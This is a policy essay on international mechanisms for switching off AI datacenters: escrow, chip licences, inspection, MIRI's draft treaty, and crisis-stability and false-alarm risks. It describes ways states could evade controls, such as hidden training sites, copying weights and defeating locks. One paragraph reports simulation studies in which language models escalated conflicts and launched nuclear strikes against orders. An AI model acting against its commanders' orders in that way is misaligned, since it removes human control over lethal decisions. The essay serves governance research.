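Doubt about whether an attack would succeed can also restrain A. If an aggressive A thinks an attack has only a 30% chance of success, its expected gain is 3, so a penalty of 4 is enough to deter it, even before counting the losses from a failed attack.

B may also expect an American lead to be temporary, and then the promise has to hold only until B catches up. But these doubts could shrink quickly. As AI takes over more of its own development, foreign governments may become more certain that dominance is possible and that they know who will have it. A penalty that once reassured them may then no longer do so.

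### Gains that outgrow the penalty

A financial stake that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country whose AI has multiplied its economy. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the stake as the economy grows, or staking things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Chips are more practical because they become more useful as AI improves.

Even so, a fixed number of chips in escrow soon becomes a small share of a country's total. If the country's computing doubles every year and it adds nothing to the escrow, a share that starts at half falls to a sixteenth after three years. The country could promise to always keep 90% of its computing abroad, but the 10% at home would grow too. After a hundredfold increase in total computing, that 10% would be ten times the country's entire original stock.

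The AI Futures Project's Plan A would hold back software while computing grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought calls this build-up "dry tinder". The project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing makes an intelligence recursion about five times faster. A recursion that would take a year with the computing available at the start would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Each year, a state could gain more by breaking the deal, and the holder of the switch would have less time to respond.

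*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the same problem for a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years of growth in computing, it would need fewer than six. In Gan's example, deterring a secret advance becomes too expensive to be worthwhile once the follower needs less than about 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 32, still short of the five years intended for the pause in Plan A. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the exact months mean little, but any arrangement that lets computing grow faces the same trend.

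A prepared switch helps because it shortens the time between discovering a violation and stopping it. Forethought would rather remove the underlying cause by stopping the growth of computing and letting software improve slowly. It concedes that progress through larger models is probably safer than progress through new methods, and that methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do.

### Leaders whose aims change

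Even if a president sincerely promises restraint, the prospect of overwhelming power may change their mind, or a successor may not feel bound by the promise. Patell and Guest calculate that B should hold back only if the chance of such a change is at most the harm from war divided by the harm from being dominated. With the earlier values of 20 and 100, the limit is 20%. If each new administration had a 10% chance of turning aggressive, B could tolerate one change of government. The chance that at least one of three would turn aggressive is 27%, so B would attack now if it expected the American advantage to outlast all three.

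This calculation assumes that an aggressive successor would break the promise. A penalty larger than the gain from dominance would restrain the successor too, unless they valued dominance even more. This is an advantage of physical arrangements over declarations, because a new president can quickly withdraw a statement, but chips in Mongolia would still be there. Patell and Guest add that regular diplomacy helps a little, because it gives the rival fresh evidence about the current leaders.

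### New datacenters and seized chips

A state could keep its promise in the datacenters that have a switch and build others without one. Patell and Guest reply that a second set of datacenters is expensive, which discourages cheating to some extent. Other states could also punish the construction of a datacenter without a switch by locking those that have one, but they would first have to find the site.

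Chip production makes a joint off-switch somewhat harder to abandon. Aarne and Petrie note that no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. A country that wanted to withdraw would have to start making chips without the switch, which would give the others time to react. They would have less time if that country had spent years building up its own chip industry, as China is doing, or had kept a large stock of older chips.

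Escrow is particularly vulnerable to seizure, because a state with AI strong enough to dominate its rivals might use it to take its chips back by force. Patell and Guest answer that whoever holds the chips can destroy them as soon as the attack begins. The attacker would therefore have to strike its enemy and capture the datacenters at the same moment, which is harder than doing either alone. Forethought suggests keeping the owner's armed forces out of the host country and its surroundings. Expiring licences would add protection, since recaptured chips would soon stop working unless the owner had also found a way around the lock.

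The owner may not need the chips back, because it could copy the model's weights and its research methods to machines at home before its rival noticed anything. Forethought expects a cheating state to do this continually. Destroying the datacenters would then remove most of the owner's computing power but leave it with the best AI in the world and a head start in rebuilding.

The host could also seize the chips. It could make little use of them without licences, but it could still demand money for not wrecking them.

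### The Iran snapback and locks on nuclear weapons

Patell and Guest see a partial precedent for automatic punishment in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under UN Security Council Resolution 2231, any party to the deal could notify the council that another was seriously failing to keep it. UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the council voted to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia could not use its own veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany started this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

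The snapback formally restored sanctions on Iran, but sanctions work only if governments enforce them, and Russia and China disputed that these were valid. A device that cuts a datacenter's power doesn't need anyone's agreement once it has been triggered. But the snapback let governments judge whether Iran had broken the deal and gave them a month to argue about it, whereas sensors would have to detect a first strike within minutes. The snapback also threatened only Iran. When the United States left the deal in 2018, it faced no automatic penalty, and Iran then stepped up its nuclear work. An agreement between rivals of similar strength would need to penalise whichever side broke its promise.

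The hardware has a precedent in permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, some of which were stationed with allied forces. They show that a government can trust a lock to work against people who might get hold of the weapon. A switch in a foreign datacenter would likewise have to work against people with physical access to it.

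But the United States designed those locks, guarded the weapons and kept the codes. As Patell and Guest acknowledge, the locks restrain individuals but leave the military as a whole free to fire. A state with a rival's switch in its datacenters would instead want to defeat it, and its engineers could study it for years. A closer equivalent would be an American missile that needed a code from Moscow to launch, and no nuclear power has ever accepted such an arrangement.

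## What an agreement between states could require and how it would be checked

An agreement could require a government to declare its large datacenters, admit foreign inspectors, install a switch, test the switch while the inspectors watch, and accept a shutdown under agreed conditions. Each requirement is more intrusive than the one before and needs a different kind of evidence to verify. A government might agree to some of them even if it would never let a rival switch off its datacenters.

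The evidence has to hold up even if a government is determined to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on a forbidden AI project and perhaps billions more on hiding it. No set of checks could rule that out, so the paper aims to slow cheating down, for example by making a secret training run take more than 100 times as long as normal, which would turn a three-month run into one of more than 25 years.

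### Declaring datacenters and counting chips

A declaration would list every site with AI chips and the number of chips at each. The rival could compare the list with satellite images and power grid records, but the images probably wouldn't show whether a datacenter is an AI datacenter or an ordinary one, and might not be enough to tell either from another industrial building.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, while the world has tens of thousands of datacenters. If the plants' records show that a country received a million chips and its declaration lists 900,000, the country has to account for the other 100,000.

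This works much better for future chips than for the millions already sold, which nobody has tracked centrally. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that smuggled chips leave few records and that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips. Governments may also refuse to declare chips at secret military sites, and a rival can't tell whether they are hiding an ordinary military secret or a forbidden project.

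### Letting inspectors in

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips and has secretly moved 5,000 of them to another site. If the inspectors pick 59 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the operator has moved only 1,000, they need to check about 300 for the same chance. Cameras and guards at the gates would stop the operator from bringing chips back just before a visit.

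A chip in its declared place could still be doing forbidden work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes several ways of checking:

- The operator logs every job, and inspectors repeat parts of some jobs in a datacenter that both sides trust. This is strong evidence, but the inspectors' machines need the operator's code and perhaps its model weights.
- Inspectors read the code once, record how the chips' power use rises and falls as they run it, and afterwards watch only the power. If they skipped the first step, a cheat could run training about 20% slower to make it look like inference.
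- Engineers divide the chips into small groups, for example of 128, and restrict the connections between groups so that they can answer users' questions but can't efficiently train a large model together.

The last method needs no access to code. Suppose the imaginary model with 500 billion weights from earlier sections runs on groups of chips whose outside connections are each limited to 10 megabits per second. By the earlier rule of thumb, 128 chips could produce about 50,000 tokens of text a second, which is less than 2 megabits per second, so users would not notice the limit. In ordinary large-scale training, however, the groups must repeatedly exchange an update for every weight. At one byte per weight, a single exchange would take almost five days, and a training run may need many thousands of them.

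Developers are learning to train models with fewer and smaller exchanges of data, so inspectors might have to tighten the limit on data transfer over time. A tight limit would also rule out legitimate work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video.

None of these checks would find a datacenter that the government never declared. The rival would depend on spies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers to find one. Barnett expects a secret project to have trouble recruiting top researchers unnoticed because there are so few of them. Watching recruitment would become less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves.

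### Installing and testing a switch

Once a switch is in place, the rival state needs to know that it can't be bypassed. For a facility switch, inspectors would have to trace the wiring from the grid, generators and batteries to the server halls, then seal the connections so that any later change would be visible. For locks on the chips, each side could take apart a random sample of finished chips, in addition to the open designs and monitored production that Petrie and colleagues want. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one kind of add-on lock in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, if those chips can be located.

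A few successful tests could not confirm that a prepared switch works 99% of the time, as assumed in the earlier comparison with missile strikes. A switch that fails on a quarter of its uses would still have about a 6% chance of passing ten tests in a row. Inspectors would need to see about 300 successful tests in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

Testing one server hall at a time would limit the computing time lost. If a campus has 30 halls and inspectors choose one each day to shut down for an hour, they reach 300 tests in ten months, and each hall loses about ten hours. But the tests would not be fully independent, because one design flaw could affect every hall. They might also miss a fault in the campus-wide controls that appears only when the whole site has to stop.

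The bigger weakness is that the host's staff might not cooperate in a crisis as they do during a drill. Inspectors could reduce this doubt by operating the switch themselves, without warning, but the host would then have nearly given the rival its own switch.

### Accepting a shutdown

The agreement would also have to say what justifies a shutdown. A missing chip, a broken seal or a refused inspection is easy to establish. The development of a dangerously capable model is much closer to what the rival fears, but the two sides could argue for months over whether it had happened. A practical agreement would probably treat the violations that are easy to establish as warning signs that such a model is being developed. A government's datacenters might then be shut down because a technician accidentally broke a seal during a repair.

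To confirm a shutdown, inspectors would check that the chips are drawing no power and then stay to make sure nobody turns them back on. Barnett describes a version of this as a last resort for states that don't trust subtler monitoring. They would power off or disconnect their chips and let the rival's inspectors check. This evidence is unusually convincing because a chip without power can't train anything, but the shutdown also stops all legitimate work. The restricted groups of 128 chips are a less disruptive option because they prevent large-scale training while letting banks and hospitals keep using existing models.

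A government might also offer to delete a dangerous model, but Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Training normally puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves many earlier versions, and the weights of the largest openly published models take up only about a terabyte. Even an honest government could not prove it had erased every copy. The agreement therefore has to stop a dangerous model before training finishes, or monitor the computers that could run it for as long as it remains dangerous.

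### What an inspector learns

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, concludes that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. An inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal how to attack the country being inspected. If no level of access is both informative enough for one side and safe enough for the other, the states keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

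After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's leaders feared that weapons inspectors would help the United States find and attack the regime, and US intelligence did use the inspections for spying.

Inspecting a datacenter switch is especially awkward because the inspector learns what a saboteur would want to know. Tracing the wiring shows which breaker feeds which hall, how long the batteries last, where the fuel is and which network cables matter. The host has accepted that the rival may stop the datacenter after a violation, but the rival could use this knowledge to stop it without a violation or to wreck the building. If the host built its military datacenters to a similar plan, the inspector would learn about those too.

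Inspections also expose the two sides unequally. The country with the better models has more secrets to lose, especially if the other side has better hackers who can exploit what inspectors see. A lagging state might value learning about the leader's training methods more than any assurance about the switch.

Cold War negotiators limited what inspectors could learn by restricting where they could go. For years, American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and checked what left through its gates, without entering the production halls. Inspectors could work in a similar way at a datacenter if all its power came through a substation at the fence, where they could test the switch without entering the building. They would have to be sure there were no generators inside, so the owner would have to give up backup power and accept more ordinary outages. Companies that sell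 reliable computing would dislike this, but a site used only for training could tolerate it, since an outage would lose only the progress made since the last saved copy of the model.

### MIRI's off switch and draft treaty

Barnett and Scher set out MIRI's preferred course in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Governments would first build an "Off Switch" and later coordinate a halt. The term covers all the technology, laws and institutions needed to restrict dangerous AI development internationally, not just a device in a datacenter. The advantage of this order is that governments could begin without agreeing that AI is already too dangerous, as long as they agree that they might one day want to stop its development.

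*The Closing Window* explains why MIRI doesn't want to leave the preparations until then. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how easily they could undo each one. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. He rates six as difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places nobody tracks, and the remaining four as reversible, including a government's refusal to allow inspections.

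A president who rejects inspections this year can accept them next year, but by then inspectors may have many more hidden chips to find. Barnett also warns that the points of no return are unclear, so governments may notice one only after passing it. He recommends measures that would not yet restrict AI development, such as locating existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, and steering small customers towards renting computing power instead of buying chips.

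MIRI's draft of the later halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on the executive council that governs it. The draft's main rules are:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
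- Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep the chips in a monitored facility.
- Governments restrict research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier to hide.
- The coalition uses sanctions and visa bans against countries that don't comply, and disrupts their projects if necessary.

People could keep using existing models. The limits are reasonably consistent with each other. Sixteen chips outside the monitored sites, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, could reach 10²² operations in 18 days, so small unapproved runs would be easy to hide. But the same chips would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴.

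Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the treaty's upper limit. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

### Smaller training runs and hidden sites

A limit on operations gets weaker every year because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated the improvement at about sixfold a year. A result that needs 10²⁶ operations today would then need

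10²⁶ ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, and

10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two.

The next table shows how this affects someone hiding a datacenter. It assumes a 100-day training run on chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second and draw 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed | Power drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 41 MW |
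| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 7 MW |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 1 MW |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 | 0.2 MW |

Even the first of these sites uses less than 100 megawatts, the level below which Epoch AI's analysts start to have trouble finding datacenters. The third would fit inside an ordinary commercial building. After about two years and seven months, achieving the same result would take fewer than 10²⁴ operations, which is MIRI's limit. After three and a half years, 16 unmonitored chips could achieve it in a year.

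The rate is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. After two years, the hidden site would need eight chips, or a single server, at the highest rate and still need about 3,200 at the lowest.

Developers need chips to test new methods, so restricting large datacenters could slow the improvements that make small ones dangerous, though it would not stop them. This is why MIRI's treaty restricts research as well as training. The research rules are the hardest part to check, because a new training method can exist on a laptop or in somebody's head.

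How much these improvements weaken a switch depends on what the rival fears. If it fears falling behind, large datacenters remain a good target, because the leader can use the same improvements there at a much larger scale than at any hidden site. If it fears that anyone might reach a certain level of AI capability, such as the ability to help design a biological weapon, a switch on large datacenters only delays this.

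### How a halt would end

Most proposals for a halt give more detail on how to start it than on how to end it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how eight earlier treaty regimes end, including START, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on reducing nuclear arms. None set out conditions for declaring its purpose achieved, and they mostly specify how a dissatisfied country can leave.

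Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely resuming AI development. These would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the member states could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. A fixed date is easy to verify, but companies that expect the halt to end could spend the last year preparing to race. If the halt instead ended after a period without serious AI accidents, anyone who wanted it to continue could stage an accident.

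A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke intends this for cases where a country outside the agreement suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier datacenter so far took around four months, so the members would have time to respond before that country finished building.

Finke assumes that the members can't switch off one another's computing, so their main reason to comply is reputation. Adding a switch makes the right to withdraw much harder to draft. Suppose the United States gives notice that it will withdraw while its chips still need China's signature. If China must keep signing, its switch is useless just when the United States is about to race ahead. If China may stop signing, the United States can withdraw only by losing the use of those chips. One compromise would be to let China refuse signatures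 for new training but not for running models already in use.

The locks should also open automatically when the halt expires, unless the members vote to extend it. Otherwise, any single country with a veto over the licences could prolong the halt, and a government that foresaw this would be reluctant to install the locks.

### The case against an agreement

Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give up useful AI, surrender the US technological lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Anyone who thinks the chance is far smaller will think the treaty sacrifices too much. Building the off switch first partly answers this objection, because preparing for a halt sacrifices much less than halting. But a sceptic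 may fear that governments would find other uses for a complete register of the world's AI chips.

A more practical worry is that states would cheat. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly violated it for years, as Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, later admitted. By cheating, a closed society could beat an open one that kept its promise. But the convention had no inspections. Under START, as Barnett points out, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. This suggests that agreements with inspections are more reliable than promises alone, although 800 chips are much easier to hide than a missile.

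Some countries fear the rules more than the technology. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Pakistan warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the council that control of AI by a few companies and countries is a bigger risk than powerful AI. A treaty that concentrates chips in a few monitored places and puts Washington and Beijing in charge would confirm both fears. People could still rent computing from a distant datacenter, but only if its owner were willing.

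An agreement between the two powers might also not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before somebody else did. They expect that the two could persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join. That is plausible for countries that buy all their chips, but less so for one that already has a stockpile.

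### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and again in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Roytburg reports that the United States proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Two days before the presidents' summit in Washington, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

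The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). According to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, but neither measure as described involves shutting anything down.

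Bessent said in November that the next dialogue, in Shenzhen, would include sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met there on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in any major military action that uses AI. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work.

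A promise to keep a human involved is very hard to check, because each side would have to see inside the other's military command. An incident channel is more useful for a kill switch, since one government could use it to ask the other to stop a runaway system, though the other could refuse. Barnett suggests that the two countries start by telling each other where their major AI datacenters are. This would concede little, because most of the largest ones are already visible in satellite images, and it would give each side a first list to check.

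## How a switch could make a crisis more dangerous

Governments would negotiate a kill switch in calm times, but it would still be there when relations collapsed. If the United States and China were close to war over Taiwan, each would wonder whether the other was about to use the switch.

A crisis is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to attack first out of fear that the other is about to. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) gives this definition for nuclear weapons and credits the idea to Schelling, who observed that the fear of a surprise attack could itself push a state to attack. Schelling thought this fear could lead two states to war if they were already in a severe dispute, but he did not think it was the only cause of war, or even the main one.

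Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, warn that newer technologies may achieve what only nuclear weapons once could, which creates incentives to strike first. A switch that turns off a rival's AI could be one of these technologies if the rival's armed forces depend on that AI.

### Disabling military AI at the start of a war

Suppose, with invented numbers, that State B fears an attack by State A. B loses nothing if there is peace, 60 if A attacks first, and 50 if B attacks first. B therefore gains by attacking only if it thinks the chance of an attack by A is above 50/60, or 83%. Now suppose B has a switch that can shut down the datacenters that direct A's drones and air defences. The table assumes that whichever state attacks first has already disconnected its own datacenters from the other's switch.

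| Who can switch off the other's military AI | Cost to B if B attacks first | Cost to B if A attacks first | Chance of an attack by A above which B should attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 60 | 83% |
| B only | 20 | 60 | 33% |
| Both | 20 | 80 | 25% |

Giving A a switch as well makes waiting more dangerous for B and gives B even more reason to attack, so it does not restore the balance.

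Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang used a comparison with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to argue that datacenters should stay vulnerable. The treaty kept cities vulnerable, but both superpowers worked hard to make their missiles able to survive an attack. Vulnerable missiles are dangerous because the enemy is tempted to destroy them and their owner is tempted to fire them early. The comparison with cities therefore fits a datacenter that serves shops and students better than one that directs air defences, which is more like a missile silo.

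Armed forces are making some datacenters part of their command systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a US programme to link military command systems, using AI to sort incoming information and speed up commanders' decisions. The programme also aims to connect nuclear command and communications to the same network. If China could switch off the computers that run it, American officers might not know whether a shutdown was part of a dispute about AI or the start of a nuclear attack.

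Leaving military datacenters out of any agreement that gives a rival a switch would only partly solve the problem, because armed forces also use commercial AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* points to 2025 Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. Chips can't identify the military work themselves. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a chip would have trouble detecting whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. To protect their essential work, the armed forces would therefore have to move it to separate buildings.

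Those buildings would then be the best place to hide an attempt to build superintelligence. One compromise is to exempt them from the switch but divide their chips into the small restricted groups described earlier, which would prevent large-scale training. The armed forces would keep the AI they already had, and the rival would have less reason to fear what was happening inside. The rival would still need some way to check that the chips were divided, and armies rarely accept foreign inspectors.

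A government has good reason to keep a kill switch for its own military AI. Fujimoto and Benz cite experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated conflicts. All five models in a 2024 study tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and some of the 12 newer models in a 2025 study launched nuclear strikes against orders. Commanders should be able to stop such a system immediately, and that ability gives an enemy no advantage unless the enemy can access the controls.

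### Acting before the rival does

A government that fears a shutdown has milder options than war. Acton sorts the steps a state could take if it feared a nuclear attack by speed, from launching its own weapons within minutes to building new ones over years. A state worried about its datacenters could similarly disconnect the rival's switch in minutes, copy its own model weights to other sites in hours or days, and build datacenters without a switch over several years.

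Precautions can look like preparations for an attack. In August 1978, after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast, the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and dispersed planes from them. That made the bombers harder to destroy, but Acton notes that such steps can signal escalation even when leaders don't intend to. If Beijing moved its best models to a military bunker during a crisis, Washington could reasonably conclude that Beijing was about to do something that would justify a shutdown.

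Operating licences add a deadline. A government whose seven-day licences will not be renewed knows its chips will stop within a week. If it was considering a cyberattack that needed those chips, it has to launch the attack within days or give it up. A facility switch sets no deadline, but it can be used without warning, so a nervous government may disconnect the switch at the first sign of trouble.

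However, a state that cannot stop a frightening project may see war as its only choice. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A switch would give such a country another option. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* similarly concludes that a standoff based on sabotage can be stable if each side can see enough of the other's projects and can sabotage them, and that governments could improve both abilities.

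The balance differs from one kind of switch to another:

| Switch | How it could calm a crisis | How it could reward acting first |
|---|---|---|
| The host government's own | The host can pause a project that frightens its rival | Hardly at all, unless the rival breaks into the controls |
| A supplier's licences | The supplier can respond without using force | The buyer may act before its licences run out |
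| A joint off-switch | Each side can stop the other's project without a strike | Either side may use it to open a war, or disconnect it for fear of that |
| Compute escrow | The owner loses its chips if it attacks | The owner may try to recapture the chips at the start of an attack |
| Automatic degradation | An attacker loses some of its own computing | The rival may fake the trigger and then attack |
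| Secret access to a rival's grid | The holder may feel less need for missiles | The holder may use the access before engineers remove it |

A particular danger of automatic degradation is that an enemy could forge evidence of a first strike, causing the device to cut power to the victim's own military datacenters. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that forging an authenticated message is probably harder than jamming one. But if the device relies on radar or seismic sensors, creating a false signal may be easier than completely hiding a real one. Each government would also have an incentive to negotiate for a trigger that it secretly knew how to fool.

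In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, the RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose nearly the opposite of a kill switch. They would make the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. A country confident that its AI could survive an attack would have less need to act early. But a frightened rival can't stop a project that can survive an attack. Resilience therefore suits the AI that countries already rely on better than it suits a secret attempt to build superintelligence.

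### Hackers and a central switch

An attacker who breaks into a kill switch can use it. A group of lawyers and technologists argued in the Washington Examiner in July 2026 that a mandatory switch would "invite new risks and dangers" for infrastructure critical to the US economy. They want regulators to require testing, secure design and resilience instead. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* adds that AI agents are becoming part of banking, power grids and water systems, so a switch on the agents becomes a point of failure for all of these systems.

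Both articles criticize Lieu's House bill, but the objection that a switch gives hackers a target applies less to the bill than they suggest. The bill would require each covered company to be able to stop its own systems. OpenAI already can, so hackers have a target there even without the law, although the bill would make such a control mandatory for every covered company. The objection is much stronger against a single authority that licenses chips worldwide.

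A single switch controlling many datacenters could give an enemy planning a war what it would want, a chance to disable them all at once. Suppose that 20 datacenters each have their own switch, and that hackers have a 5% chance of taking over each switch in a given year. The average loss is one datacenter a year, and if the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of losing all 20 is practically zero. If one central switch controls all 20 and hackers have the same 5% chance of taking it over, the average loss is still one datacenter a year, but the chance of losing all 20 at once rises to 5%.

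*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that states might also slip backdoors into the chips' security hardware. A backdoor could shut the chips down on a signal or at a set time. It could also introduce small, unpredictable errors that slow a rival's research, much as Stuxnet disrupted Iran's centrifuges.

Someone other than the two rivals might use the switch. If criminals or a third country shut down American datacenters through a switch that China was known to hold, Washington would naturally blame China. Nuclear strategists worried about a similar "catalytic" war, which a third party starts between two others. A signed record of every shutdown order would help investigators, but an attacker with a stolen key could still produce a valid signature.

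Two safeguards would reduce these dangers. If several parties had to approve an order, a thief would need several keys, and a government would find it harder to use the switch to punish a company at home. Governments could also limit what one order can do, for example to stopping two of the 20 datacenters for three days. A surprise attack through the switch would then stop at most a tenth of the computing, which is hardly worth starting a war for. The same order could still interrupt a training run at a single campus, but it would achieve little against a project spread over all 20 sites, so the limit works best where training remains concentrated.

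### How often a reviewer would be wrong

A shutdown can also start with an honest mistake. Suppose that inspectors review 20 large datacenters every month, and that 1% of their reviews of innocent sites wrongly find a violation. If every such finding leads to a shutdown, the 240 reviews a year produce

240 × 0.01 = 2.4 wrongful shutdowns a year,

and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁴⁰ ≈ 91%.

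Most alarms would be false, because real violations are presumably rare. If there is one violation across the 20 sites every five years, and the review catches 90% of violations, there are 0.18 genuine alarms a year. About 13 of every 14 alarms are then false. Officials who learn this from experience will hesitate at the next alarm, and a government planning to cheat can count on their hesitation.

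A crisis leads to more false alarms because frightened governments check more often. Daily reviews of the same sites would mean 600 reviews and about six false alarms in a month, when each side was ready to believe the worst of the other.

More reviewers would help. The next table assumes that each one wrongly accuses an innocent site 1% of the time, catches a real violation 90% of the time, and makes mistakes independently of the others.

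| Who must find a violation | Wrongful shutdowns a year | Chance of catching a real violation |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 2.4 | 90% |
| Both of two reviewers | 0.02 | 81% |
| Any two of three reviewers | 0.07 | 97% |

Letting any two of three reviewers decide is better in both respects than relying on one, and would lead to a wrongful shutdown only about once in 14 years. But the reviewers have to use different evidence, or one faulty power meter could mislead all three. In June 1980, a failed computer chip made US warning displays show Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert. Reviewers also need some political independence, since a close ally of the accuser may vote with it regardless of the evidence.

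The United States and Russia feared that computers unable to handle the year 2000 might generate false warnings of a missile attack, so they set up a joint office at an air force base in Colorado. Officers from both countries watched the warning data together there from 30 December 1999 until mid-January. A similar office for AI could let officials ask about a suspicious datacenter before they shut it down. It would be more useful than the planned channel for reporting incidents, because officers from both sides would see the same data.

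Inspectors need time to investigate an alarm, and a brief pause would give it to them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes escalating measures against an AI system that is fighting human control from circuit breakers for accidents, which act automatically and are easy to reset, like a halt in stock market trading. A first alarm could similarly pause new training for three days while inspectors visited, and only a confirmed violation would lead to a longer shutdown. A false alarm would then lose three days of training, which is tolerable in a run that lasts months. The pause should not apply to models already in use, because the people who depend on them can't wait three days.

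### Hospitals, banks and other users

Most of the damage from a wrongful shutdown could fall on people outside the dispute. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and advises organisations to have a plan. The June order against Anthropic gave some idea of this disruption. Lieu complained that Washington had "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world".

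An accidental outage gives a better measure of the possible harm. On 20 October 2025, a software fault disrupted Amazon's cloud datacenters in Northern Virginia for about 15 hours. Ookla, which runs the outage tracker Downdetector, counted more than 17 million user reports involving over 3,500 companies in at least 60 countries. Customers of several British banks had trouble reaching their accounts. CyberCube, a firm that models losses for insurers, estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million. If each wrongful shutdown did similar damage, 2.4 a year would cost insurers about $90 million to $1.4 billion annually, and many losses are uninsured.

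The best figures for hospitals come from July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined. The affected services included some that staff use directly in treating patients, such as health records and medical imaging.

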